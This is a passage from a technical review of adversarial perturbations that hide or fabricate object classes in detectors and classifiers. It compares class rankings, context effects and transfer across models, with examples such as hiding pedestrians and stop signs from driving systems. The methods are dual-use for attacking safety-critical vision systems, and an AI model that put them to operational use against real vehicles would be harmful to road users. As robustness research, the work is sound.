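Teli and Oh attacked a Faster R-CNN model with a ResNet-50 feature network, trained on COCO's 2017 training set. Of eight road-related classes, they dropped bicycles, buses and motorcycles, so the only vehicles left were the two classes with the most training data. For each of the five remaining classes, they computed a separate pattern from at most 500 images. After pilot runs, they chose a noise budget of 10, a confidence threshold of 0.7 and 250 epochs (passes through the images). They then plotted both blind degrees for each class, separately against the number of epochs and the size of the noise, and ranked the classes by these curves.

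| Rank | Larger budget, image-level | Larger budget, instance-level | More epochs, image-level | More epochs, instance-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most resilient) | person | person | person | person |
| 2 | car | car | stop sign | car |
| 3 | traffic light | traffic light | car | traffic light |
| 4 | truck | truck | traffic light | stop sign |
| 5 | stop sign | stop sign | truck | truck |

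The two measures rank all five classes in the same order as the budget grows, but as the number of epochs grows, they agree only on the ranks of people and trucks. Stop signs come second by one measure and fourth by the other.

People are the hardest class to suppress in every column, which makes this the firmest result. Teli and Oh also report that noise too faint to notice was enough to hide the other four classes in most images, but not people. They give the budget rankings more weight because the budget determines how visible the noise is. This gives attackers a good reason to care about the budget, but it doesn't make the epoch rankings less valid, because more epochs can also strengthen an attack without making the noise more visible.

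The ranks don't show how far apart the classes are. Teli and Oh report no repeated runs or error margins. They also don't explain how they turned each curve into a single rank, which matters if the curves cross. With 500 images per class, an image-level blind degree near 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a difference of less than about 0.06 between two classes could plausibly come from the choice of images. A second run with the images in a different order would probably produce a different pattern, as it did for Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and perhaps a different blind degree.

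The experiment has no untargeted pattern for comparison either, so the ranking may only describe how well each class withstands universal noise in general.

### Training frequency, object counts and size

Teli and Oh leave the reasons for the ranking to future work. One possible reason is the amount of training data. According to COCO's annotation files, the "training samples" they list for each class are the number of images that contain it. The same files also give the number of labelled objects in each class, which can be used to calculate the average number per image.

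| Class | Training images | Labelled objects per image |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 64,115 | 4.1 |
| Car | 12,251 | 3.6 |
| Traffic light | 4,139 | 3.1 |
| Truck | 6,127 | 1.6 |
| Stop sign | 1,734 | 1.1 |

The classes are listed in order of their budget ranking. Ranking them by number of training images gives almost the same order, with only trucks and traffic lights swapped, and ranking them by objects per image gives exactly the same order. Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, measures how closely the rankings agree.

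| Ranking | Correlation with training images | Correlation with objects per image |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budget, both measures | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| More epochs, instance-level | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| More epochs, image-level | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Five classes are too few for these values to be reliable. About one in 24 random orderings of the classes would have a correlation of 0.9 or more with the number of training images. The two explanations are also hard to separate because the classes with more training images mostly have more objects per image too.

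If a class's frequency in the training data affects how hard it is to suppress, it probably does so by changing what the detector learns. A detector trained on 64,115 images containing people may recognise them from more varied cues than it uses for stop signs, so a single pattern has more cues to disrupt. The amount of data available to the attack is a less likely cause, because every class has far more than the 500 images that the attack can use.

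The number of objects per image would affect the ranking even if every object were equally easy to hide, because both blind degrees rise with that number.

This could also explain the odd position of stop signs in the epoch rankings. Suppose the detector still finds one stop sign in each of 40% of the images, and three cars in each of 35%. Stop signs then have the higher image-level blind degree (0.40 against 0.35), but cars have the higher instance-level blind degree (1.05 against 0.40).

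In that case, a single stop sign may be harder to hide than a single car, which would reverse the published order. If an image contains four cars and each survives the attack independently, only 12% of cars have to survive for 40% of the images to keep at least one. With one stop sign per image, 40% of the signs have to survive. This calculation is rough, because the labels include distant cars that the detector may miss even without noise, and cars in the same image may not survive independently. Teli and Oh could have settled the question without a new attack by dividing the surviving detections by the clean ones for each class.

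Object size does not explain the order well. Liao and colleagues found small objects easier to hide than large ones in their image-specific attack. Traffic lights usually fill much less of an image than trucks, yet they rank above trucks in all four columns. Size might still contribute, but another factor would have to outweigh it here.

Trucks may rank low because a truck counts as hidden once the detector labels it a car or a bus, whereas COCO has no class that closely resembles a traffic light. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020), a study of image classifiers, gives this idea some support. It found differences in robustness between classes across many datasets, network designs and training schedules, and partly attributed them to classes that share features with others. Counting relabelled trucks separately would test the idea on a detector.

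However, an object's size in the image can matter a great deal within a class. *AdROD* (2026), which proposes a defence for detectors, includes an outdoor test with a printed patch on a stop sign and a camera on an approaching vehicle. Against the undefended detector, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres. Its success rate was 0.78 between 12 and 8 metres, 1.00 between 8 and 4, and 0.46 closer than that. *AdROD* attributes the failure at long range to the camera not capturing the pattern well enough, and the drop at close range to the scarcity of close-ups when the patch was optimised. Noise added directly to the pixels avoids the camera problem, but a universal pattern could also do worse on sizes that were rare in its training images. Two classes might therefore differ in how hard they are to suppress simply because one varies more in size.

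### Class-by-class damage from an untargeted pattern

Chow and colleagues describe the harm from their TOG attacks as "equally detrimental to any class", which seems to rule out any ranking of classes. Their evidence is a plot of the AP of all twenty PASCAL VOC classes for YOLOv3-MobileNet, with and without each attack. For the image-specific attacks, the claim is close to true, but only because every AP falls to a very small value, leaving almost no differences to compare. An attack with a smaller budget might have shown which classes fail first.

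In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) repeat the class-by-class comparison for image-specific attacks, but not for the universal attack. They again find an AP of almost zero for every class.

In the original plot, the universal attack greatly reduces AP, but by less than the other attacks do. The remaining mAP of 20.44 could mean that every class keeps an AP of about 20, or that half the classes fall to zero and the other half keep about 40. Chow and colleagues give no numbers for individual classes and do not test whether the classes differ. Their plot is therefore good evidence that an untargeted pattern harms more than a few classes, but weak evidence that it harms them equally.

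"Equally" could also mean that every class loses the same number of points or the same proportion of its clean AP, and these differ when clean APs differ. If the universal pattern left every class with 28% of its clean AP, in line with the mAP, a class with a clean AP of 85 would lose 61 points and one with a clean AP of 45 would lose 32.

Even exact values for each class would not provide the missing comparison for Teli and Oh's ranking, because PASCAL VOC includes people and cars but no trucks, traffic lights or stop signs. A better shared measure is the success rate that Chow and colleagues define for vanishing attacks, which is the share of clean detections that no box covers after the attack. They calculate it over all classes together, but calculating it for each class, with both one-class and untargeted patterns, would allow a fair comparison, provided that relabelled objects were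 counted separately.

### Class differences in a balanced dataset

Any differences between classes in CIFAR-100 image classification can't come from training frequency or the number of objects, because every class has 500 training images and each image counts once, under one label. The dataset groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five. *CD-UAP* attacks each superclass in turn with a budget of 10 and a preservation term for the other 95 classes. The table gives six of the results for the VGG19 classifier, with the drops and the selectivity gap in percentage points.

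| Attacked superclass | Clean accuracy | Drop | Drop as share of clean accuracy | Drop on other classes | Selectivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large natural outdoor scenes | 79.0% | 70.8 | 90% | 13.1 | 57.7 |
| Household furniture | 77.4% | 63.8 | 82% | 15.8 | 48.0 |
| Small mammals | 56.0% | 47.6 | 85% | 15.1 | 32.5 |
| Vehicles 1 | 82.2% | 44.0 | 54% | 18.0 | 26.0 |
| People | 52.2% | 31.6 | 61% | 14.7 | 16.9 |
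| Flowers | 76.4% | 33.8 | 44% | 20.6 | 13.2 |

Of the 20 superclasses, people show the smallest drop in accuracy in points, but they also have the lowest clean accuracy and so the least room to fall. As a share of clean accuracy, their loss is larger than that of flowers, insects (55%) and "vehicles 1" (bicycles, buses, motorcycles, pickup trucks and trains). The rank of small mammals changes even more when loss is measured this way. Their drop of 47.6 points is unremarkable, but it removes 85% of their correct labels, a share that only the outdoor scenes exceed.

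The selectivity gap has the same weakness. The raw gap is larger for "vehicles 1" than for people, but if both drops are first divided by the clean accuracy of the classes concerned, the gap is about 28 points for the vehicles and 40 for people. Reporting only the raw gap can therefore reverse the order of two classes. Flowers are hard to suppress by every measure. They keep more than half of their correct labels, and the attack on them does more damage to other classes than most of the attacks in the table.

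The result for people does not support Teli and Oh, because the "people" superclass consists of babies, boys, girls, men and women, and the attack succeeds if the classifier calls a boy a man. A COCO detector would label both as "person", so this confusion would not count as an error. The low clean accuracy probably reflects how hard it is to tell these five classes apart in 32-by-32-pixel images.

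The order of the superclasses is fairly similar on both classifiers. On the second, ResNet56, the gap is 55.5 points for outdoor scenes, 17.8 for people and 6.6 for flowers. Over all 20 superclasses, the rank correlation between the two classifiers' gaps is 0.90, and the same four superclasses have the largest gaps on both, as do the same three with the smallest. Clean accuracy predicts the gap much less well, with a rank correlation of only about 0.37 on VGG19.

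*CD-UAP* also attacks five groups of three ImageNet classes on four classifiers, with a budget of 15. On three of the classifiers, the groups have the same order by gap: aircraft, sharks, frogs, a mixed group (rackets, radiators and radios) and space objects. On ResNet50, aircraft and sharks swap places. The size of the gap is less consistent across classifiers. For space objects, it ranges from 1.5 points on VGG16 to 22.9 on ResNet50.

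Some classes can be harder to disrupt than others even with equal training data, and these differences can recur across networks when the dataset and the attack stay the same. Shared features do not explain all of them. Flowers resist best, although roses and tulips look more alike than a bed and a lamp and so should be easier to confuse. Because each perturbation has a preservation term, a small drop may mean either that the attacked classes are hard to disrupt or that disrupting them would do too much damage to other classes.

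### Recent measurements on detectors

In detector tests from 2026, the order of classes changed easily with the attack and the model. None of these tests used a one-class universal perturbation, so they can't directly confirm or refute Teli and Oh's ranking.

*AdROD* includes four of the five classes. It tests patches that hide objects from a YOLO detector, with one attacked object per image, so the number of objects does not distort the comparison. The table gives the success rates without any defence.

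| Class | Images | Success rate of each patch |
|---|---|---|
| Person | COCO | 0.587, 0.685 |
| Traffic light | Own recordings | 0.443, 0.729 |
| Stop sign | COCO | 0.375, 0.701, 0.728, 0.851 |
| Car | Own recordings | 0.868, 0.913 |

People are the hardest class to hide when each class is judged by its strongest patch, as Teli and Oh also found. Cars are the easiest, although they came second in three of the four earlier rankings. When each class is judged by its weakest patch, stop signs are the hardest. The four stop-sign patches differ by up to 0.476, about twice the largest difference between the strongest patches for any two classes (0.228). The patches also differ in shape and placement, and the cars and traffic lights come from different footage than the people, so class is only one possible cause of these results.

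Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compare cars with a combined group of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Their detectors use point clouds measured by a laser scanner (LiDAR), and their attacks add, shift or remove points. The table shows the percentage of clean AP that two of the detectors lost on the nuScenes driving dataset.

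| Detector | Attack | Cars | Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| PillarNeSt | Adding points | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| PillarNeSt | Shifting points | 20.2% | 38.9% |
| PillarNeSt | Removing points | 24.6% | 41.1% |
| PointPillars | Adding points | 85.4% | 36.5% |
| PointPillars | Shifting points | 10.0% | 23.9% |
| PointPillars | Removing points | 25.9% | 17.7% |

On PillarNeSt, cars were more robust than the pedestrian group under all three attacks, the opposite of the ranking in which people are hardest to suppress. On the older PointPillars, the order depended on the attack. Chandorkar and colleagues attribute the pedestrian group's weakness to simple shapes that occupy few cells of the detector's grid, which is a form of the size explanation. Because point clouds are very different from photographs, the result is stronger evidence against a general ranking of classes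 than against a ranking for cameras.

For cameras, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the same noise on Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, both with ResNet-50 feature networks. The noise produced many more detections on Faster R-CNN, especially of riders and motorcycles. Although this result concerns extra boxes rather than hidden objects, it shows that the classes most affected can change even between closely related detectors.

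Simulation could help because it lets an experimenter change the object and keep everything else the same. In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) present a system for attacking the surface textures of simulated objects, with ten objects, nine weather conditions, five camera paths and three detectors. They tested 100 of the 5,400 possible combinations, and in 14 of these the detector missed the object even without an attack. But they paired each object with its own scene, so if a bench proves harder to hide than a car, the cause could be the bench or its scene.

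## What the perturbation exploits: context and class features

A pattern that hides people could interfere with the people's own features or with the surroundings that help the detector recognise them. Noise over the whole image interferes with both, so its effect can't show which matters. Patches are more informative because an experimenter can keep them away from the objects.

### Hiding a class from the corner of the image

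Saha and colleagues put a square patch in the top-left corner of PASCAL VOC photographs and optimised it to make YOLOv2 miss one class. The patch measures 100 by 100 pixels in a 416 by 416 image, less than 6% of the area. Its pixels can take any value, so it has no perturbation budget. For each class, they used only images in which the patch overlaps no object of that class.

Saha and colleagues attack only YOLOv2's class probabilities, not its objectness scores, because they want to remove correct detections rather than add false ones. Wherever the image contains an object of the attacked class $c$, the attack lowers the class probability $p_c$ by increasing the loss $-\log p_c$. The universal version starts with a black square patch and updates that same patch over 100 passes through the training images.

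The attacked classes lost about 21 points of AP on average, but they differed enormously. The table shows eight of the twenty.

| Attacked class | Test images | Clean AP | AP with universal patch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 68 | 79.25 | 29.66 | 49.59 |
| Train | 74 | 87.59 | 42.07 | 45.52 |
| Bird | 91 | 77.19 | 39.70 | 37.49 |
| Cat | 80 | 80.59 | 44.41 | 36.18 |
| Car | 255 | 79.47 | 60.26 | 19.21 |
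| Person | 643 | 75.41 | 65.20 | 10.21 |
| Chair | 227 | 64.92 | 58.28 | 6.64 |
| Dining table | 106 | 77.39 | 77.12 | 0.27 |

Aeroplanes, trains and birds often appear against typical backgrounds such as sky or railway tracks, so a detector may rely on context more for them than for chairs. Cats don't fit this explanation, since they appear almost anywhere. On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, universal patches lowered AP from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people. As in Teli and Oh's experiments, people were harder to hide than cars.

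The image-specific version of the attack lowered the average AP from 76.04 to 55.42. As controls, Saha and colleagues tried white and random-noise patches, which were harmless, and an out-of-context patch, which left the average at 75.93. The drop must therefore come from the patch's optimised content rather than from the mere presence of something unusual in the corner.

The fixed patch did as much damage as patches computed for each image, unlike the universal noise of Chow and colleagues, but only at full size. With patches 75 pixels wide, the image-specific attack lowered the detector's score by 9.3 points and the universal one by 4.6. The image-specific attack ran for at most 250 steps per image, so it may not have reached its full strength.

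Saha and colleagues state that their patches don't affect other categories, but they give no AP for those categories. Their loss makes some side effects likely. YOLOv2's softmax covers only object classes, with no "background" class, so any probability removed from "person" goes to other classes. The loss does nothing to lower objectness, so a hidden person may reappear as a false detection of another class.

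### How distant pixels change a box's score

The part of the image that can influence a given output of a network is that output's receptive field. It grows with every layer whose filters cover more than one position. For filters of width $k_l$ and step sizes $s_i$, its width in pixels after L layers is

$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i<l}s_i$$

YOLOv2 reduces a 416-by-416-pixel image to a grid of 13 by 13 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. At that resolution, each layer of 3-by-3 filters widens the receptive field by 2 × 32 = 64 pixels, and six such layers would widen it by 384, almost the width of the image. The score of a box in the bottom-right corner can therefore depend on pixels in the top-left corner.

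A 1-by-1 filter adds nothing to the sum, because $k_l-1=0$. Saha and colleagues replaced all the filters in YOLOv2's later layers with 1-by-1 filters, then computed new universal patches for the modified detector. The average AP was 59.55 without the patches and 59.57 with them. The patches no longer reduced AP, but the modified detector's clean AP was about 17 points lower than the original's.

This shows that the patch needs a wide receptive field to reach the objects, but not that it exploits context in the ordinary sense, such as the association between aeroplanes and sky. The patch might instead send a disruptive signal unrelated to the scene through the same layers.

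### Training a detector to use less context

The main defence that Saha and colleagues propose, Grad-Defense, keeps YOLOv2's filters and discourages the use of context during training. For each detection, it measures how strongly the class score $y^c$ depends on each position of an intermediate feature map A:

$$\beta_{ij}=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|,\qquad \hat\beta_{ij}=\frac{\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\hat\beta_{ij}$$

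The normalised values $\hat\beta_{ij}$ add up to 1, so the loss is minus the share of influence from inside the box B, or −0.7 if that share is 70%. Training pushes the loss towards −1, where the surroundings would have no influence on the score. The limit follows the box, so a large object keeps a large receptive field.

Another approach was to change the training data by cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it into another where it doesn't belong. The table compares these approaches, using universal patches computed separately for each model.

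| Detector | Clean AP | AP with universal patch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original YOLOv2 | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.61 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.25 |
| Out-of-context training images | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.32 |
| 1-by-1 filters in later layers | 59.55 | 59.57 | none |

Grad-Defense nearly halves the damage and lowers clean AP by only 0.76 points on average. Clean AP falls by about five points each for sheep and potted plants but rises by 2.5 for buses. So much protection for such a small average loss of accuracy suggests that YOLOv2 uses more context than it needs.

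The detector trained on images with pasted objects gives the best evidence that learned context matters. It has the same receptive field as the original, so a distant patch can still affect every box. Only the training images changed, and the drop shrank by three quarters. However, a pasted object is also foreign material in a photograph, so the training may have reduced the drop by teaching the detector to ignore patches.

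### Replacing the whole background

*Attack Anything* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of context on a larger scale with an untargeted attack. It leaves the objects in COCO images unchanged and replaces everything around them with one optimised pattern. The control fills the same area with random noise.

For the detector YOLOv5x, the mAP at an IoU of 0.5 was 0.689 on clean images, 0.593 with random noise and 0.261 with the optimised pattern. For YOLOv3, the figures were 0.661, 0.574 and 0.360. If random noise does harm only by removing the real background, that loss accounts for between a fifth and a third of the optimised pattern's reduction in mAP, and the pattern's content accounts for the rest.

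The objects that the detector still found were mostly surrounded by other objects, such as people inside a bus or a phone in front of a person. The unchanged bus separates its passengers from the pattern, which suggests that the pattern works best at close range. Unlike Saha and colleagues' patch, the pattern reaches the edges of isolated objects, so it may disturb their outlines as well as their context.

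### Patterns that make a class appear

If detectors respond to class features in noise, an attacker should be able to add an object that isn't there. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, do this with a guide image that contains the desired object, for example a cat. Their attack changes the victim image until its internal features resemble those of the guide:

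$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_i\left|\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{v}_i^{adv}-\mathbf{v}_i^{g})\right|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i^{adv}$ and $\mathbf{v}_i^{g}$ are channel i of the feature maps of the perturbed image and the guide, and H and W are the height and width of the maps. The weight $\mathbf{w}_i$ is large for channels that raise the "cat" score and for positions where the guide's features are strong. The attack therefore copies mostly the cat's features and few from the sofa behind it.

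The universal perturbations were computed on 1,000 images with a budget of 16 and tested on 200 new ones. On COCO, the chosen object appeared in 42.6% of cases for Faster R-CNN and 78.8% for YOLOv5. On BDD100K, a driving dataset with more uniform scenes, the rates were 89.3% and 97.4%. Concentrating on class features also helps. In an image-specific test on Faster R-CNN, weighting both channels and positions raised the success rate from 26.3% to 42.1%.

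When Zhang and colleagues amplified the universal perturbations for display, they could recognise the general outlines of a bird, a cat, a person and a rider. These outlines are partly a product of the method, because the loss optimises the perturbation to reproduce the features of a single guide image in the same places. They show that faint class features are enough to produce a detection, but not that an attack without a guide image would reach the same solution.

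Work on classifiers suggests that universal perturbations might exploit features of the class itself. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) optimised universal noise to produce a chosen label, without using a guide image. The resulting patterns still contained shapes such as dog heads, birds and the outlines of cars. They then cut 64 random squares from each pattern and tested each square alone. The squares in which the class was easiest to recognise also produced the chosen label most often, so the visible shapes cause much of the effect.

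### Whether hiding leaves the same trace

In a linear model, such as the linear copy of a classifier that Gupta and colleagues use, reversing every sign in the noise that suppresses a class would raise that class's score. On this account, a pattern that hides cats should also show a cat, because an outline stays visible when its contrast is inverted.

An attacker who wants a detector to report a cat that isn't there needs the pattern to work in only one place, and can choose that place. A pattern that hides cats has to work wherever they are and at any size. A single inverted cat outline would rarely line up with a cat, so a repeated texture seems more likely. The attack can also succeed without altering cat features, by adding features of another class, making the area look like background, or disrupting the context.

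Several experiments found traces of the class that replaces the hidden one. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) compared a classifier's raw outputs for a photograph, for a universal pattern, and for their sum. When the pattern was built to produce the label "sea lion", the outputs for the sum correlated strongly with those for the pattern and hardly at all with those for the photograph. With an untargeted pattern, they also correlated more with those for the pattern, but the difference was less clear. Hiding a class doesn't require any particular new label, so the replacement class could leave a weaker trace there too.

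*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* gives a similar result for a detector, using the same pattern on every person to make Faster R-CNN label people "dog" or "bird". In simulated scenes, one version of the detector recognised 98% of standing people without the pattern, 96% with ordinary pictures in the same places, and 7% with the pattern. When the optimisation did not force the patterns to look natural, they contained features of the false class rather than the hidden one, and a viewer could relate them to the intended label.

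The patches in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* only lower objectness, so they don't need to produce a false label. Even so, the patch computed on YOLOv2 to hide people resembles a crowd, much like a Georges Seurat painting of people with umbrellas. The experimenters used a crop of the painting as a control. The AP for people was 63.6 without a patch, 48.0 with a plain grey one, 43.4 with the painting and 10.7 with the optimised patch, so looking like people explains little of the effect. The patch also performed poorly upside down in photographs of printed posters, so it depends on details that the detector has learned in one orientation.

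The same work also applied patches trained on people, horses and buses to all twenty PASCAL VOC classes. The table gives the AP for the three attacked classes.

| Patch | People | Horses | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 84.5 | 82.9 |
| Plain grey | 35.8 | 22.7 | 26.9 |
| Trained on people | 5.5 | 8.3 | 13.5 |
| Trained on horses | 16.0 | 27.9 | 26.4 |
| Trained on buses | 16.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |

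The patch trained on people hides horses and buses better than the patches trained on those classes do, and the horse patch hides horses slightly less well than a plain grey patch. This suggests that what the patches exploit is mostly not specific to the attacked class. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* suggests that the person patch may work so widely because people appear alongside most other classes. A loss that lowers only objectness also does little to favor class-specific features, and a loss on the class score might give different results.

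### Separating the two explanations

Class features explain the attacks that create or relabel objects. The pattern visibly contains features of the new class, and these make the attack more successful. Context explains how a patch can hide objects it doesn't touch, although the patch has to add an optimised pattern, because covering part of the scene isn't enough. Both mechanisms are plausible for noise that covers the whole image and hides one class, but there is no direct evidence for either yet.

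Two tests could distinguish whether patterns like Teli and Oh's exploit context or class features. The first would add the "person" noise only inside the boxes around people, then only outside them, and compare how many people the detector misses in each case. The second would add the noise to a plain grey image. If the detector then reported trucks or birds, the pattern would contain features of those classes, and the detector would probably give those labels to some of the people the pattern hides.

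## What survives transfer to other models and datasets

A class-specific perturbation that an attacker computes on a substitute model must still hide the attacked class on the real detector, and it must still leave other classes detectable. A pattern that hides only people on the substitute might also hide cars on the real detector.

The selectivity gap alone doesn't distinguish a weaker attack from a less selective one. Suppose an attacker computes a pattern on detector A, where it removes 80% of people and 20% of cars. It removes 40% and 10% on detector B, and 80% and 50% on detector C. The gap falls from 60 percentage points to 30 on both B and C. On B, the pattern is half as effective against both classes but still four times as effective against people as against cars. On C, it removes as many people as it did on A but more cars, so it has lost much of its selectivity.

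### Hiding pedestrians in new footage

Metzen and colleagues used Cityscapes to compute a pattern that hides pedestrians from their segmentation network. They then added the pattern to images from CamVid, another set of labelled driving scenes. They did no fine-tuning on the new images.

| | Cityscapes validation images | CamVid |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian pixels hidden | 92% | 84.5% |
| Background pixels preserved | 86% | 79.6% |

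Both results are somewhat worse on CamVid. The share of background pixels that changed label rose from 14% to 20.4%, and the gap between the percentage of pedestrian pixels hidden and the percentage of background pixels changed fell from 78 points to about 64. A weaker attack alone wouldn't explain this. With half the budget, the Cityscapes pattern hid 81% of pedestrian pixels and changed the label of 15% of background pixels, so at a similar level of hiding, about five points more of the background changed label on CamVid.

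However, a network trained on Cityscapes is probably less certain about CamVid images, so any noise could change more of its labels there. The extra damage may therefore not come from the pattern's selectivity. Metzen and colleagues report no test with random noise of the same size, which would have shown how many labels such noise changes.

### A fixed output on another network

Metzen and colleagues also moved a pattern to a different network. This pattern makes a network output the same label map whatever the image shows; they did not move the one that hides pedestrians. The map came from an arbitrary street scene in Mönchengladbach. On new Cityscapes images, 91% of pixels received the label from this map, and on CamVid 78% did.

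They then added the pattern to images given to PSPNet, another segmentation network, and measured the results by IoU. For segmentation, IoU measures the overlap between the pixels that two label maps assign to the same class, rather than the overlap between two boxes, and is usually averaged over classes. If two maps each label 1,000 pixels as road and agree on 800 of them, their IoU for "road" is 800/1,200, or 67%. The IoU between PSPNet's output and the correct labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, so the pattern ruined the segmentation. But the IoU between the output and the desired map was only 9.5%. Metzen and colleagues conclude that the pattern transfers between networks as an untargeted attack but not as a targeted one.

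Even the 9.5% IoU may have little to do with the attack, because most street scenes have a road at the bottom and buildings at the sides and so would partly match the desired map anyway. Metzen and colleagues don't report the IoU between PSPNet's clean output and the desired map for comparison. The 9.5% also isn't directly comparable with the 91%, which is a share of pixels and so depends mostly on large classes such as road.

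The PSPNet result is only indirect evidence about class-specific patterns. A fixed output requires a particular label for every pixel, whereas noise that hides pedestrians only has to push their pixels into any other class and can leave the rest of the output unchanged. Because this goal is easier, the noise might transfer better to another network.

### Attacks on aircraft across four classifiers

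*CD-UAP* measures how a pattern made on one network affects both the attacked classes and the other classes on another network, though for image classification. For each of four classifiers, it computes a pattern against three ImageNet aircraft classes, using a preservation term and a budget of 15, then tests every pattern on all four. Each cell gives the drop in accuracy on the aircraft classes, then on the other classes, in percentage points.

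| Computed on | Tested on VGG16 | Tested on VGG19 | Tested on ResNet50 | Tested on ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 69.3 / 17.7 | 40.0 / 14.1 | 2.0 / 1.6 | 0.7 / 0.0 |
| VGG19 | 47.3 / 16.4 | 72.0 / 17.2 | 7.3 / 5.5 | 5.3 / 0.9 |
| ResNet50 | 47.3 / 22.1 | 40.7 / 16.8 | 65.3 / 16.8 | 20.7 / 6.9 |
| ResNet152 | 54.7 / 25.4 | 48.7 / 23.9 | 34.7 / 15.2 | 78.7 / 16.1 |

The ResNet50 pattern has a selectivity gap of 48.5 points on ResNet50 and 25.3 on VGG16. It keeps 72% of its damage to aircraft on VGG16, so the gap would be about 35 points if the whole attack had weakened evenly. The actual gap is about ten points smaller because the damage to the other classes grew. On ResNet152, the gap shrinks to 13.8 points, almost entirely because the attack is weaker overall. The pattern keeps 32% of its damage to aircraft there, so the gap would be 15.3 points if the whole attack had weakened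 evenly.

The VGG16 pattern has a gap of only 0.4 points on ResNet50 because it has almost no effect there. Its 2-point drop on aircraft is three images out of 150. The damage did not transfer, so the small gap is not evidence about selectivity. *CD-UAP* does not explain why patterns transfer from the ResNets to the VGG networks but not in the other direction.

In ten of the twelve transfers, the damage to other classes kept a larger share of its original size than the damage to aircraft did. The two exceptions are the VGG patterns on ResNet152, where both drops are small. These results are the best available support for the claim that damage transfers more readily than selectivity. However, the table lists the clean accuracy of the network on which each pattern was computed, even when the pattern was tested on a different network. If the drops were calculated from those accuracies, every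 drop measured on a different network is wrong.

The clean accuracies on the diagonal then give the correct drops. The VGG16 pattern would have lowered ResNet152's accuracy on the other classes by 6.7 points instead of 0.02, which is more believable for noise with a budget of 15. The ResNet50 pattern would have lowered VGG16's accuracy on the other classes by 17.5 points instead of 22.1, about the same drop as on ResNet50 itself. No gap would change by more than 2.6 points, and the damage to other classes would still make up the larger share in all twelve transfers. The claim holds either way, but the apparent growth of the collateral damage on VGG16 may be mostly an arithmetic error.

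The table also has no random-noise row, so it can't show how much of the collateral damage comes from the optimisation. Aircraft are a favourable case because they had the largest gap of the five attacked groups on three of the four classifiers.

Other studies of classifiers measure less. Gupta and colleagues report that their class-wise patterns transfer across models, but they report this only for the attacked class. The patterns in *CD-UAP* are selective on their own network, which is not true of all class-wise patterns. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) computes one universal perturbation per class to train a defence, and notes that each still attacks other classes "very effectively", so these perturbations have little selectivity to lose in transfer.

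### From classifiers to detectors

A pattern can also transfer between tasks. In *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) computed universal perturbations on image classifiers and added them to images for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. They trained a generator, a network that turns random numbers into a noise pattern, to make a classifier give each image its least likely label. The perturbation budget was 20. They stretched or tiled the patterns, which were smaller than the detectors' images. The table gives the mAP for patterns computed on the classifier DenseNet169, with different numbers of ImageNet classes in the training images.

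| Pattern | YOLOv3 on COCO | Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9 | 69.5 |
| 10 classes, tiled | 11.1 | 26.6 |
| 50 classes, tiled | 10.0 | 24.1 |
| 50 classes, stretched | 19.1 | 40.1 |
| 1,000 classes, tiled | 21.8 | 48.4 |
| Second type of generator, tiled | 23.0 | 34.8 |

The attack targets no particular class, and Zhang and colleagues do not report AP for individual classes, but the drop in mAP gives a minimum for how many classes were affected. A pattern trained on the first ten ImageNet classes, all fish and birds, lowered YOLOv3's mAP by 29.8 points. Over 80 classes, that is a total loss of 2,384 points of AP. No class can lose more than 100 points, so at least 24 classes were affected. The same calculation for PASCAL VOC gives at least nine of the twenty classes. The damage therefore spread beyond similar classes after transfer, even though the training images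 came from only a few classes. One might expect this without a preservation term.

Tiling worked better than stretching for every pattern from the first type of generator. Tiling keeps the noise at its original scale, so the detectors probably react to fine texture that stretching coarsens.

It is less clear how much of this is transfer of a learned weakness. The second type of generator, a recursive U-Net, gave results within 0.6 points of each other regardless of the classifier or number of classes, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its recursive design. If its output hardly depended on the classifier, then noise with little learned content was enough to lower YOLOv3's score by about 18 points and Faster R-CNN's by about 35. Only the further 13 and 11 points lost to the best pattern would then be due to what it learned from DenseNet169. Zhang and colleagues could have settled this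 by testing random noise, but they did not.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) supports this suspicion. It takes patches from image classification and tests them on five detectors using COCO, with and without added natural noise. The patches alone lowered mAP by 3.0 to 4.4 points. Patches and noise together lowered it by 16 to 21 points, for example from 45.66 to 25.54 on YOLOv11. The paper doesn't report results for noise alone, so the noise may have caused most of this larger loss.

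### Attacks on people across detectors

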